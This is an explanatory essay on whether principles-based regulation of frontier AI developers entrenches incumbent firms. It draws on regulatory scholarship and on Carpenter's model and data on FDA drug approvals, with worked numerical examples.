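# Do principles-based AI oversight regimes entrench incumbents that supervisors already trust?

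## Rules, principles and supervisors' judgement

Principles-based regulation relies mainly on broad standards, such as "maintain adequate financial resources", and firms and their regulator work out what each standard requires in a particular case. Rules-based regulation instead relies mainly on specific requirements whose meaning the rule-maker fixes in advance. Real regimes mix the two. Britain's financial regulator made the principles-based approach famous in the 2000s, and versions exist in accounting, tax and corporate governance. More recently, policymakers have considered it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

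A supervisor is the public body, or its staff, that monitors and assesses individual firms. Where the law sets only a broad standard, the supervisor usually decides whether a firm's conduct meets it. This freedom to decide what a standard requires of a particular firm is called discretion. The concern is that supervisors may use it, knowingly or not, in favour of incumbents, the established firms they already know. This would disadvantage entrants, which are firms trying to enter the market, or to grow in it, without a long record of dealings with the supervisor.

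### Three wordings of one duty

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them can get round the developer's safeguards and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train. A legislator could write a duty to protect the weights in at least three ways.

"Models must be secure" is a principle. It gives the purpose and leaves the rest open, including which attackers the developer has to keep out and how much it should spend on doing so. The developer answers those questions itself and may learn only later whether the supervisor agrees. (Economists and American lawyers often call a principle a "standard"; the two words are interchangeable here.)

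"Weights must withstand an attack by an organised criminal group" is an outcome-based rule, which specifies a result and leaves the method to the developer. It is much tighter than the principle about the type of attacker, but nobody can observe whether weights would survive an attack that has not happened. The supervisor has to infer this from test intrusions, the system's design and what the developer's staff report, so assessing compliance still takes a good deal of judgement.

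"Weights must be stored in encrypted form on servers with no internet connection" is a rule in the ordinary sense. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether a developer has complied with it. But a developer can comply and still have unsafe weights, because encrypted offline storage does nothing to stop a bribed employee.

The legal scholar Julia Black (2008) made a similar comparison for stockbrokers in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*. A "bright-line" rule, one with a single measurable test, might require a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. This rule is easy to apply, but some customers would do better if the broker took longer, and a broker can escape it by bundling small orders into large ones. A detailed rule could add definitions and exceptions for such cases. It would fit its purpose better, but it would be harder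 to apply and would leave new gaps between the items on its list. The corresponding principle, that a firm must pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly, is hard to evade. Its certainty depends on whether the firm and the regulator mean the same thing by "fairly".

Black argues that beyond a certain point precise wording does not bring the certainty lawyers tend to expect from it. Very precise rules multiply and begin to conflict, and a firm can no longer tell which of them governs its case. On this account, certainty comes from a shared understanding of what the words require among the firm, the regulator and any tribunal that may rule on them. This matters for entrants because a shared understanding grows out of repeated dealings, and an incumbent has had more of them.

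### What rules and standards cost

The standard economic account of the choice between rules and standards comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. A legislator or regulator decides what a rule requires before anybody acts, whereas an adjudicator decides much of what a standard requires when judging what somebody has already done. Rules therefore cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided after they act.

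A little arithmetic shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. After *n* applications the rule is the cheaper choice if

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, if *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 40 to apply. The rule takes less time overall once there are more than 30 cases. Speed limits are applied millions of times a year, so it makes sense to write them as numbers. But if technology changes so fast that the rule is obsolete after 20 cases, the regulator has spent 1,200 hours on it, where the standard would have taken 900, and must start again. Having few regulated firms also favours a standard, because there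 are fewer cases.

The total cost of a rule or a standard does not show who pays it. The regulator bears most of the cost of writing a rule, and does so once for all firms. Under a standard, each firm pays for its own interpretation, and a small firm may need nearly as much legal and technical advice as a large one.

A further difficulty with frontier AI is that nobody yet knows what a good rule would contain. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, based their case for starting with principles largely on this point. They argued that the risks were poorly understood and many safety practices were new. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, depended on how well the tester could draw them out, and the developer's own staff were best placed to do that. Regulators had limited expertise and could not see much of the relevant information, so on this argument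 they would find it easier to judge whether a company's practice was adequate than to prescribe one.

Schuett and colleagues therefore recommended imposing high-level principles first, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers met them, quickly building up the regulators' own expertise, and moving towards rules as good practice became clear. They assessed each requirement separately instead of classifying a whole regime as principles-based or rules-based, and thought that duties to report information about models could be quite specific from the start. Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and from the 1990s shifted towards a more principles-based regime, after finding that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents.

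Schuett and colleagues note that principles give regulators significant discretion, can lead to bias or arbitrariness, and allow a regulator to treat firms differently according to their compliance history, of which an entrant has little or none. They also base their advice partly on the assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, because the handful of companies then at the frontier had millions of customers and valuations in the billions. That reasoning fits incumbents but gives little reason to think a firm trying to join them could handle the same uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if one of their assumptions fails.

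### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Current frontier AI rules mostly ask developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. They are modelled on policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each adopted by 2024, and that 16 companies promised to adopt at a summit in Seoul that year. According to Schuett and colleagues, these policies typically name the capabilities that would call for extra protection, commit the company to testing for them, set out the protective measures it would then take, and commit it to pause if it cannot take them. California enacted a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and keep to it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks something similar of the developers that sign it. Supervisors have a great deal of discretion if the wording of the rules lets them reject a framework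 as inadequate, but much less, with correspondingly more left to the developer, if they may only check that the developer followed it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. A safety case for an AI model might start with the claim that the model will not give a novice meaningful help in building a weapon. It then divides that claim into smaller ones that test results and expert assessments can support, such as that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards hold up against determined users. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier system. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the argument holds together and whether the system is "safe enough", which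 still means applying a principle, in this case to a long technical document.

### The rulebook and the practice

Black shows why reading the rulebook is not enough to measure a supervisor's discretion. She distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, in which broad principles have a leading place in the written rules, from substantive principles-based regulation, which is defined by how supervisors behave. She calls a regime with both "full" principles-based regulation.

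The substantive form of principles-based regulation has five features, though a regime may have only some of them. Supervisors and firms talk repeatedly about what a requirement means and settle disagreements by looking to its purpose. Enforcement depends on the firm's attitude, starting with negotiation and escalating if that fails. Supervisors look at outcomes. Firms share responsibility for working out what compliance involves. Supervisors also deliberately rely on firms' internal management and controls, concentrating on whether these can deliver the result.

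None of this requires principles in the rulebook. British Columbia's securities law was rewritten around principles in 2004, but the new act had still not come into force four years later. The province's securities regulator instead changed how it monitored firms and enforced the existing law, and so took a principles-based approach in practice without the new act. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, cites a comparison by the lawyer David Kershaw, which found that the accounting provisions that applied to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, were almost identical to their British equivalents. The two countries applied them differently. Conversely, Black warns that a regime of principles can become box-ticking if regulators or courts read the principles rigidly.

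A detailed rulebook still leaves supervisors discretion over which firms to inspect, which breaches to pursue, how much evidence to ask for and when to accept a promise to do better. They can be lenient about a detailed rule, but cannot easily be stricter than it allows. Black observes that when a firm games the rules and misses the intended outcome without breaching any of them, a regulator with no principle to invoke has no basis for enforcement. Detailed rules therefore give an unpopular firm some protection against harshness, but do much less to stop a supervisor from going easy on a favoured one.

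### Interpretive risk

A firm subject to a principle has to decide for itself what the principle means, and may get it wrong. Interpretive risk is the risk that a firm reads a standard in good faith and the supervisor later disagrees. Black points out that a "wrong" reading is simply one that the final arbiter, whether regulator, tribunal or court, does not share.

Breaching a broad principle can be expensive, as a case against Citigroup shows. Traders at the bank's London office built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No detailed rule prohibited this, because no rule-maker had imagined it. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for breaching two principles, one requiring care and diligence and the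 other requiring proper organisation and control of its affairs. The case is good evidence that principles can cover conduct that rules miss. It is also evidence against the claim that discretion always protects established firms, since few firms were better established than Citigroup.

According to Black, regulators can reduce interpretive risk by issuing guidance, which makes a wrong reading less likely, and by restraining enforcement, so that a wrong reading has less serious consequences. For example, they can allow a firm to defend itself by showing that it took proper care. If a regulator does neither and punishes every small breach, firms will demand detailed rules, and the regime will no longer be principles-based. Even before that happens, firms that are unsure what enforcers will accept tend to be cautious and don't use the freedom to innovate that principles were supposed to give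 them.

Black takes up an argument from Robert Baldwin, another scholar of regulation, that principles and negotiation work best with firms that know what they are meant to do and are inclined to do it. For firms that are ill-informed and ill-intentioned, bright-line rules work better, because the supervisor can tell them to comply. A supervisor who follows this advice needs some view of a firm's competence and motives before deciding how to treat it, including whether to show restraint.

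That view is close to what trust means here: a supervisor's belief, before examining new evidence, that a firm will meet the standard. Black uses the word more broadly, for mutual confidence between regulator and firm. The ultimate paradox of principles-based regulation, according to Black, is that it can build trust over time but needs the core of that trust to exist before it can work. An incumbent and its supervisor may have built that trust over years of dealings, but the supervisor has to start from something else with an entrant.

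## The argument that supervisors' judgement entrenches trusted firms

Suppose two developers each ask a supervisor for permission to release an AI model. The models are identical and safe. One developer has already released several models under this supervisor without trouble, and the other has never dealt with the supervisor. The law requires only that a model be "safe enough", and the supervisor approves a release once it is at least 95% confident that the model meets that standard.

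Before seeing any test results, the supervisor puts the chance that the model is safe at 90% for the developer it knows and 70% for the newcomer. Both models then pass a test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe models 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the supervisor's new confidence in each model:

Known developer: (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 96%

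Newcomer: (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%

The known developer can go ahead. The newcomer has to pass a second, independent test, which would raise the supervisor's confidence to just over 95%. The test takes time and money, and one safe model in ten fails it.

The supervisor here is honest and holds both models to the same threshold. The whole difference comes from its initial beliefs, and a better test would nearly remove it. If only 1% of unsafe models could pass, the supervisor would be more than 99% confident in each model after it passed one test.

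Whether the extra test entrenches incumbents depends on how much it burdens the newcomer. Entrenchment means a regulatory advantage large and lasting enough to keep out or hold back entrants that are as safe as incumbents. A week's delay would hardly create such an advantage, but a year's delay might, especially if the newcomer runs out of money before release and so never builds the record that would have raised the supervisor's opinion of it.

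### The six premises

The argument that principles entrench incumbents generalises from cases like this. It has six premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Principles leave the supervisor to judge compliance. If officials given the same file often reach different decisions, that supports the premise. It would be false in practice if published guidance, courts or an agreed test settled most cases.

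2. When evidence about a product is incomplete, the judgement rests partly on beliefs about the firm. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers identical files with the firm's name changed or removed. If the decisions stay the same, the premise fails.

3. Those beliefs are firmer or more favourable for incumbents. Familiarity, a supervisor's knowledge of a firm from past dealings, makes beliefs firmer, but a firm with a bad record may be worse off than a stranger. Supervisors' internal ratings would show which is more common. Firmness may help by itself, since an unsure supervisor has more reason to wait for further evidence.

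4. Those beliefs bring material benefits, such as faster approval, lower requirements or lighter supervision. Approval times and inspection records can show this if researchers compare firms with similar products. Sometimes a supervisor announces the benefits. Risk.net's *FSA to reward good "principles-based" practice* reported that Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) might offer well-run, open firms lower capital requirements and less frequent risk assessments. What firms actually received is better evidence than the offer.

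5. The benefits hold back entrants that are as safe. Supporting evidence might include firms that gave up an application for regulatory reasons and then sold the same product safely in another country. If newcomers enter just as often where the benefits are large, the premise is in trouble. Firms that never enter leave few records, and in frontier AI the cost of chips and staff may stop most of them before a supervisor does.

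6. A workable rules-based regime would do this less. The fair comparison is with rules that somebody could write now, including their gaps. Good evidence would come from an industry that switched approach, or from two countries that regulate the same product differently.

If the first five premises are true, supervisors' judgement holds back safe newcomers. This is a reason to prefer rules only if the sixth premise is also true, because supervisors with detailed rulebooks still choose whom to inspect and how much evidence to request.

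### Telling entrenchment from its look-alikes

Incumbents may get easier treatment because they are safer. If the 90% and 70% in the example match the past records of known developers and newcomers, the supervisor is reasonable, and incumbents as a group have earned their lead. But a safe newcomer still gets stricter treatment because of other newcomers' failings, so even accurate trust can entrench incumbents.

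Researchers can test whether a supervisor's trust is accurate by tracking accidents caused by products that only just won approval. Averages over all approved products can mislead, because one group may include many products that were never in doubt. If newcomers' borderline products cause fewer accidents than incumbents', the supervisor has asked more of newcomers than safety justified. If the accident rates are equal, it held both groups to the same level of risk, and the newcomers' remaining disadvantage is the extra work of proving their case.

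Economies of scale also favour incumbents. A large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more sales, whether it is governed by rules or principles. Comparing a large company that enters a market where it has no record with a small firm that has spent twenty years under the same supervisor can help separate the effects of scale and trust. If the large company waits longer for approval of a similar product, scale is unlikely to be the reason.

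However, supervisors often know larger firms better. The FSA had set up the Smaller Businesses Practitioner Panel to represent smaller firms, and the panel's *Annual Report 2006/7* (2007) described the difference in how the FSA dealt with firms. Larger firms typically had a relationship manager, an official assigned to them. Most of the 18,000 small retail firms dealt with a contact centre instead, so even a long-established small firm could be almost unknown to its supervisor.

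Capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, because of that industry's influence. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes material capture, in which officials are swayed by incentives such as the prospect of a well-paid job at a regulated firm, from cultural capture, in which they absorb the outlook of people they meet constantly. According to the essay, discretion makes capture worse because supervisors have wide latitude over what to investigate and what penalties to impose. But a captured supervisor may be lenient to the whole industry, including newcomers, and a supervisor can favour an incumbent without being captured, as the one in the thought experiment did.

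If trusted firms' advantage comes from material capture, banning officials from taking industry jobs should reduce it, while giving the supervisor a newcomer's reliable safety record from another country should not. If the advantage comes from the supervisor knowing those firms better, the record should reduce it and the ban should have no effect. Cultural capture is harder to isolate because the same meetings give supervisors both knowledge of a firm and sympathy for it.

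### Black's paradox of trust

Black's paradox is that principles can build trust between a regulator and firms but need some trust to exist first. Firms have to believe that the regulator will explain its goals clearly and apply its principles predictably, and the regulator has to believe that firms will pursue the purpose of a principle rather than do the least they can get away with. If both believe this, they can talk through hard cases, which gives them more reason to trust each other. Otherwise, Black expects the principles to have little effect on practice. Black is describing a whole regime, but a single entrant has a similar problem, because it needs some trust to have the dealings with the regulator that build more.

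London's junior stock market, AIM, offers one way round this. When Black wrote, its rules did not specify how much of a company's stock had to be available to the public, but people in the market knew that the London Stock Exchange expected at least 10% in practice. A company seeking admission had to appoint and retain an adviser, known as a Nomad, to guide it on what the rules meant. A newcomer with no history with the exchange could therefore pay to rely on its adviser's. Black notes that outsiders can unsettle such unwritten understandings, and that the exchange had to spell some of them out when it restated the rules in 2007.

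The FSA's Treating Customers Fairly programme, which left firms to work out what fair treatment required of them, had no equivalent of the Nomad. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) reported that some supervisors had come to expect very specific measures that the FSA did not require, including customer focus groups and "mystery shopping" (researchers posing as customers). A firm in regular contact with its supervisor would probably hear of such expectations early, while other firms might learn of them only after failing to meet them.

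### The case that principles help newcomers

The FSA argued that principles would make life easier for small firms. Black lists this among the FSA's four main reasons for the change. The others were that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct, that principles would last longer as markets changed, and that the FSA hoped firms would attend to the purpose of the rules. In 2007 Compliance Week reported the FSA's view that thousands of rules could be "bewildering" for smaller firms. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, had earlier said that simplifying the handbook would help "particularly smaller ones who do not have access to expert advice", according to Investment Executive's *UK regulator focuses on simplifying the rulebook*.

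This is partly right, because reading several thousand pages of rules costs a firm of five people nearly as much as a firm of five thousand, and an entrant has to do it before earning anything. It is less clear whether principles save that money. Faulkner warned in *Insurance Times* that without detailed rules and guidance, firms might need expensive compliance consultants even more, but Black and colleagues cite research in which managers turned to lawyers and other experts less often under principles. Black later described a substantial consultancy business around Treating Customers Fairly, with anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" between financial institutions buying the latest compliance models, though nobody had yet studied in detail how firms carried out the programme.

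Small firms' representatives doubted that these firms would find principles easy. The panel's chairman, Mark Rothery, wrote that this idea typically came from the FSA and larger firms, not from small firms. In a 2006 survey of more than 4,000 regulated firms, a large majority of the smaller ones said that the FSA had not properly explained what principles-based regulation meant or how it would work. Only 41% of smaller firms met the FSA's March 2007 deadline for putting Treating Customers Fairly into practice. The panel blamed these firms' lack of relationship managers and said that size alone did not explain the problem. That fits the familiarity explanation, though the panel existed to speak for small firms and the change to principles was at an early stage. The survey also covered only firms that the FSA already regulated, so it missed those still trying to enter the market.

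A stronger argument for principles is that they leave room for new methods. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a specific rule requiring developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. OpenAI developed that technique for language models, and Schuett and colleagues cite later research suggesting that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may be better at making it refuse harmful requests. The rule would have written an incumbent's method into law and stopped an entrant from replacing it with a better one. This is a serious difficulty for the sixth premise, since rules drawn from existing practice tend to describe what incumbents already do. Under a principle, the entrant is free to try another method, but must persuade a supervisor who knows neither the firm nor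 the method.

### Starting with principles for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues' early proposal to start with principles and move towards rules rests on seven assumptions. Five concern how little anyone knows about the risks and who is best placed to judge or improve safety practices. The other two are that developers need close oversight because their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

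Some entrants can handle the delay of finding out what a supervisor will accept better than others. A large technology company moving into frontier AI can pay for advice and afford to wait. A firm far from the frontier would be exempt, because Schuett and colleagues confine the regime to frontier developers. The assumption that entrants can cope looks weakest for a young company with its first frontier model, even one that has raised billions, because it may have nothing else to sell. If it spends $100 million a month, a six-month delay costs it $600 million. An incumbent facing the same delay can keep selling its previous model.

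There is little direct evidence on how young AI companies cope. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, criticised the US Federal Trade Commission for withdrawing guidance relevant to AI training data and supposed that many startups would want it back. That guess is plausible, but the post does not measure the harm to startups.

Other parts of the proposal would make supervisors more familiar with incumbents. Schuett and colleagues call a collaborative relationship between regulators and developers vital, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They warn about regulatory capture, but even an official who resists it will know the host company far better than they know any newcomer. The later move to rules could help entrants by telling them what to do, unless regulators merely copy into the rules what incumbents did in the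 meantime. Schuett and colleagues also accept that more rules might be preferable if legal certainty were a key policy objective. A government that wanted more companies at the frontier would have good reason to prioritise legal certainty.

Several later proposals also preferred judgement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommended the approach for Britain, with an expert regulator that could adapt its requirements as the technology changed. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argued for supervisors with wide access to company information and discretion over when to step in, and suggested that companies that are open with supervisors could earn lighter oversight. This may suit entrants better than rewarding a long record, because a company can be open from its first day. However, the supervisor still needs some dealings with a company to tell openness from good presentation.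 Wills concedes that discretion can produce biased decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would limit supervision to goals that no other form of regulation can achieve and that outweigh the risks of discretion.

Another response is to leave small entrants outside the regime. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A small company would then avoid the uncertainty at first, but it would have no record with the supervisor when it grew large enough for the law to apply. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number of American companies at the frontier at three to six, few enough for each to have its own supervisory team, and suggests tiers of supervision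 if many more arrive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) addresses smaller developers more directly, recommending that developers share supervisory services and that rules be proportionate to a model's capability. These measures would reduce smaller developers' disadvantage but not remove it. The paper also insists that the laboratories being judged must not write the rules.

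## Why a neutral regulator may favour firms it knows

In the example of the two AI developers, the supervisor thought the newcomer's model was less likely to be safe. But a regulator may favour a firm it knows even if it expects that firm's products to be no safer than anyone else's. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) showed mathematically that larger and older firms would tend to get faster approval even if every firm had the same political influence and made equally good products. He applied the result mainly to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new prescription drug before a company can sell it.

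Regulation that favours large firms does not by itself show that they have captured the regulator, because Carpenter's model produces the same pattern with a regulator that no firm has captured. Carpenter was answering the economist George Stigler, who advised scholars to work out a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. On that reasoning, favouring large firms would be evidence of capture.

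### Deciding when to stop waiting

The FDA can withdraw a dangerous drug after approving it, but Carpenter assumes that the damage to the agency's reputation is permanent, so approval is effectively irreversible for the regulator. Delaying approval gives the agency more evidence, but patients who want the drug and the company that wants to sell it can put pressure on the agency, directly or through politicians.

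The regulator should therefore not approve a drug as soon as the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Suppose a drug looks barely worth approving. If the regulator waits a month and the new results are bad, it has avoided a mistake that it could not have undone. If the results are good, it has lost only a month. Waiting is worth less when the regulator already knows enough that new results are unlikely to change its mind.

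Carpenter describes the evidence that arrives during a review with the equation

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

Here *t* is the time since the review began, and *X*(*t*) is the total harm the regulator has observed in trials by then. The drug's danger, *μ*, is the average rate at which it harms people. The term *z*(*t*) is random variation with mean zero and variance *t*, and *σ* scales it. True harm grows in proportion to time, while the random part typically grows only with the square root of time, so *X*(*t*)/*t* tends to get closer to *μ* the longer the review lasts.

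The regulator starts with a belief about *μ*, and the variance of that belief, *s*, measures how unsure it is. After a review of length *t*, the variance has fallen to

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

The regulator approves the drug when its estimate of the danger drops below a limit. If it had nothing more to learn, it would set the limit at the point where the harm equals the benefit of approving. It sets a stricter limit while *S*(*t*) is large, because further evidence could still change its mind, and loosens the limit as *S*(*t*) falls.

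Carpenter then supposes that some firms are more careful than others, and adds a firm-specific term, *ξ*, to the danger of every product a firm makes. The regulator cannot see *ξ* directly but learns about it from each product the firm submits. It starts out less sure about a new firm's drug because it is uncertain about *ξ* as well as the drug itself. With a firm that has submitted many products, it starts out surer and applies a looser limit throughout the review. Carpenter proves that, of two firms with the same *ξ*, the one with more past submissions can expect a shorter review, provided the regulator approves its product.

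The regulator in this model favours firms it knows because it has less to gain from waiting in their case, not because it dislikes uncertainty for its own sake.

Familiarity can outweigh a below-average safety reputation. Carpenter compares an unknown firm with a familiar firm that has a worse reputation, assuming that their products are equally dangerous and get identical trial results. The worse reputation raises the regulator's estimate of the danger, while familiarity loosens the limit. Both effects fade as trial evidence accumulates, but the effect of familiarity fades faster, roughly as 1/*t*² compared with 1/*t* for reputation. The familiar firm therefore comes out ahead only if its reputation is not too bad and approval comes fairly early.

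### A worked example

The effect is easier to see in a simplified example that replaces Carpenter's stopping rule with a confidence threshold. The regulator approves a product once it is 95% sure the danger is below 1. Each test measures the danger with a random error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 1. To keep luck out of the comparison, suppose each firm's test results average exactly what the regulator expected of that firm.

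| Firm | Expected danger | Standard deviation of the regulator's belief | Confidence before testing that danger is below 1 | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.50 | 1.0 | 69% | 10 |
| Known | 0.50 | 0.4 | 89% | 5 |
| Known, with a worse record | 0.55 | 0.4 | 87% | 8 |

The arithmetic is simplest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. If the regulator's best estimate of the danger is 0.5, it needs a precision of about 10.8 to be 95% sure that the danger is below 1. Its belief about the unknown firm starts with a precision of 1, and each test adds 1, so it needs ten tests. Its belief about the known firm starts at 6.25, so it needs five. For the firm with the worse record, the regulator's best estimate is closer to the limit, so it needs a precision of about 13.4. Its belief about that firm also starts at 6.25, so it needs eight tests.

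The regulator expects the known firm with the worse record to make a more dangerous product than the unknown firm, but still approves that product two tests sooner. If both firms' test results averaged 0.5, the known firm would need only six tests.

This advantage has limits. If the regulator expected a danger of 0.6 from the known firm and its results averaged the same, the firm would need 11 tests, one more than the unknown firm. If its record were so bad that the regulator expected a danger of 1.2, it would need 20 tests even with results that averaged 0.5, because the regulator would be slow to change a belief it held with confidence. An entrant with an outstanding product also loses less by being unknown. If both firms' results averaged zero, the unknown firm would need three tests and the known firm two.

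### What the model leaves out

Carpenter's model takes the flow of applications as given, but real firms choose what to submit. If high standards kept every bad product away, the regulator would have no reason to review applications carefully. But if it then relaxed, firms would start submitting bad products again. Carpenter therefore expects regulators to remain uncertain about what they receive, but does not model this in full.

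The regulator in the model also has a perfect memory, whereas real regulators lose knowledge of particular firms when staff leave. Carpenter suggests this loss might hurt a famous company less, because new staff would already have heard of it. Familiarity might also stop helping if reviewers cling to their first impression of a firm, since they would then learn little from its later submissions.

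Carpenter also notes that delay hurts a start-up more than a company with other products to sell. This would be true even if every review took equally long, and it is also true of AI developers.

The model's predictions also differ from those of capture theory. If large firms get faster approval because the regulator knows them, their lead should be much smaller over firms with similar numbers of past submissions. A firm's reputation for safety should also affect how long its reviews take, which capture theory does not predict.

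### Drug approvals from 1979 to 2000

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues tested the prediction about past submissions in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004). They collected review times for 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, although gaps in the sales data left about 459 in the main comparisons. Unlike most earlier researchers, they included drugs that the FDA had not approved. This roughly doubled the estimated effect of firm size, so studies of approved drugs alone had probably understated it.

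Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of applications from the firms with the largest sales, but only 15% of those from small firms. When Carpenter and colleagues accounted for how many drugs each firm had already submitted, the estimated effect of sales fell by 31%. When they also accounted for mergers, the drop was 46–55%. They concluded that familiarity alone explained 30–55% of the large-firm advantage. About six more past submissions were associated with a review three months shorter.

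The lower end of that range is better supported. Merged firms got approval about seven months sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute much of this to the FDA's knowledge of the companies that had combined. But they also argue that a merger makes the agency less sure about a firm at first, and a merger can change a company in ways unrelated to familiarity.

The researchers found no consistent evidence that political clout explained the advantage. Foreign firms, which cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than American ones. Older firms waited longer than younger ones with similar sales and numbers of submissions. Firms that spent more on lobbying did get faster reviews in a simple comparison, but most of the evidence for a lobbying effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for past submissions. The lobbying data were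 weak because they came from 1997 and 1998, and the researchers had to assume that they also reflected firms' influence in earlier years.

The benefit went to firms that had recently submitted many drugs, the firms reviewers would know best. The result for older firms suggests that a long history in the industry is not enough to get it.

Another possible explanation is that firms that apply often may get better at writing applications, an advantage a newcomer could partly match by hiring experienced staff. Carpenter and colleagues argue that large merging companies already know how to deal with the FDA, so the benefits of merging are more likely to come from what the FDA learns about them, though they accept that this is not conclusive. They also did not compare how safe the drugs proved after approval, so we cannot tell from their results whether the FDA was right to be quicker with firms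 it knew.

They did find that firms with more past submissions were more likely to receive a priority rating. The FDA assigns this rating before a review begins, and it puts the drug on a faster track. Large sales did not have the same effect. This fits the idea that the regulator's beliefs about a firm shape its treatment from the start, though experienced firms may also have had more important drugs to submit.

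### Being first

Carpenter's model includes a separate advantage for the first drug that treats a disease. Patients with no treatment press hard for approval, but once a reasonably good drug is available, many of them stop. The regulator then has less reason to hurry with the next drug, even if it is better. After the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, political pressure for further AIDS drugs eased, and for the next several years new ones took longer to approve.

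*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, Carpenter and others, 2010) looked for this effect in 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later entrants waited longer, and an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue was associated with an extra 3.6 months. The pattern depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the firm, which is evidence against regulatory capture.

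It also suggests that not every advantage of early products comes from trust. A start-up with the first drug for a neglected disease could benefit from pressure by patients as much as a large company could. Large companies may still benefit more often, because they can afford to enter more new markets, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute another 15–20% of the large-firm advantage to the politics of particular diseases.

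### The effect of user fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress passed a law that let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promised to aim for a decision within six months on the most novel drugs and within 12 months on others. Six years after the law passed, the average review time had fallen from about 30 months to less than 12.

*Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (Olson, 2000) examined drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 1995 to see whether the reform had affected firms differently. Olson (2002) later reported that before the reform, the FDA reviewed drugs faster for larger firms, firms with more FDA experience, and firms that specialised in drugs or spent more on research. In the first three years after the reform, none of these characteristics was related to review time. Foreign firms still had an advantage,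 but a smaller one. Olson concluded that the FDA had begun to treat firms more equally.

Carpenter's model suggests why this might happen. If the regulator can respond to doubt about an unfamiliar firm by waiting, a deadline limits the delay. Deadlines could therefore help entrants, though they might also reduce safety. The fees also paid for more reviewers, but Olson points out that earlier increases in the FDA's budget had done little to shorten reviews.

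In Carpenter and colleagues' data, the effect of past submissions halved after 1992, as Olson's results would suggest, but the effect of firm size barely changed. Taking account of submissions and mergers removed about 63% of the size effect before the reform, but only about 7% afterwards. Familiarity seems to have become less important while something else continued to help large firms.

Part of the disagreement may come from the samples. Olson looked only at drugs approved in the first three years of the new system, and Carpenter and colleagues found that limiting a sample to approved drugs tended to hide the advantage of size. A study of 884 drug applications from 1990 to 2004, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status*, also found an advantage for firms with high scientific status, measured by how often other drug companies' patents cited theirs. Drugs from firms in the top 15% spent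 about 200 days less in review than drugs from a firm of median status.

Status in basic science or in unrelated kinds of treatment mattered more than status in the drug's own field. Status also had little connection with measures of quality such as priority ratings. This looks more like trust in a company's name than knowledge of its relevant work. However, a priority rating reflects a drug's likely usefulness rather than its safety, so the study leaves open the possibility that high-status firms' drugs were safer.

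### Medical devices and published guidance

Being first is a disadvantage in FDA review of medical devices. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 approved high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, that companies had submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a new product category spent 34% longer in review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay this long added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

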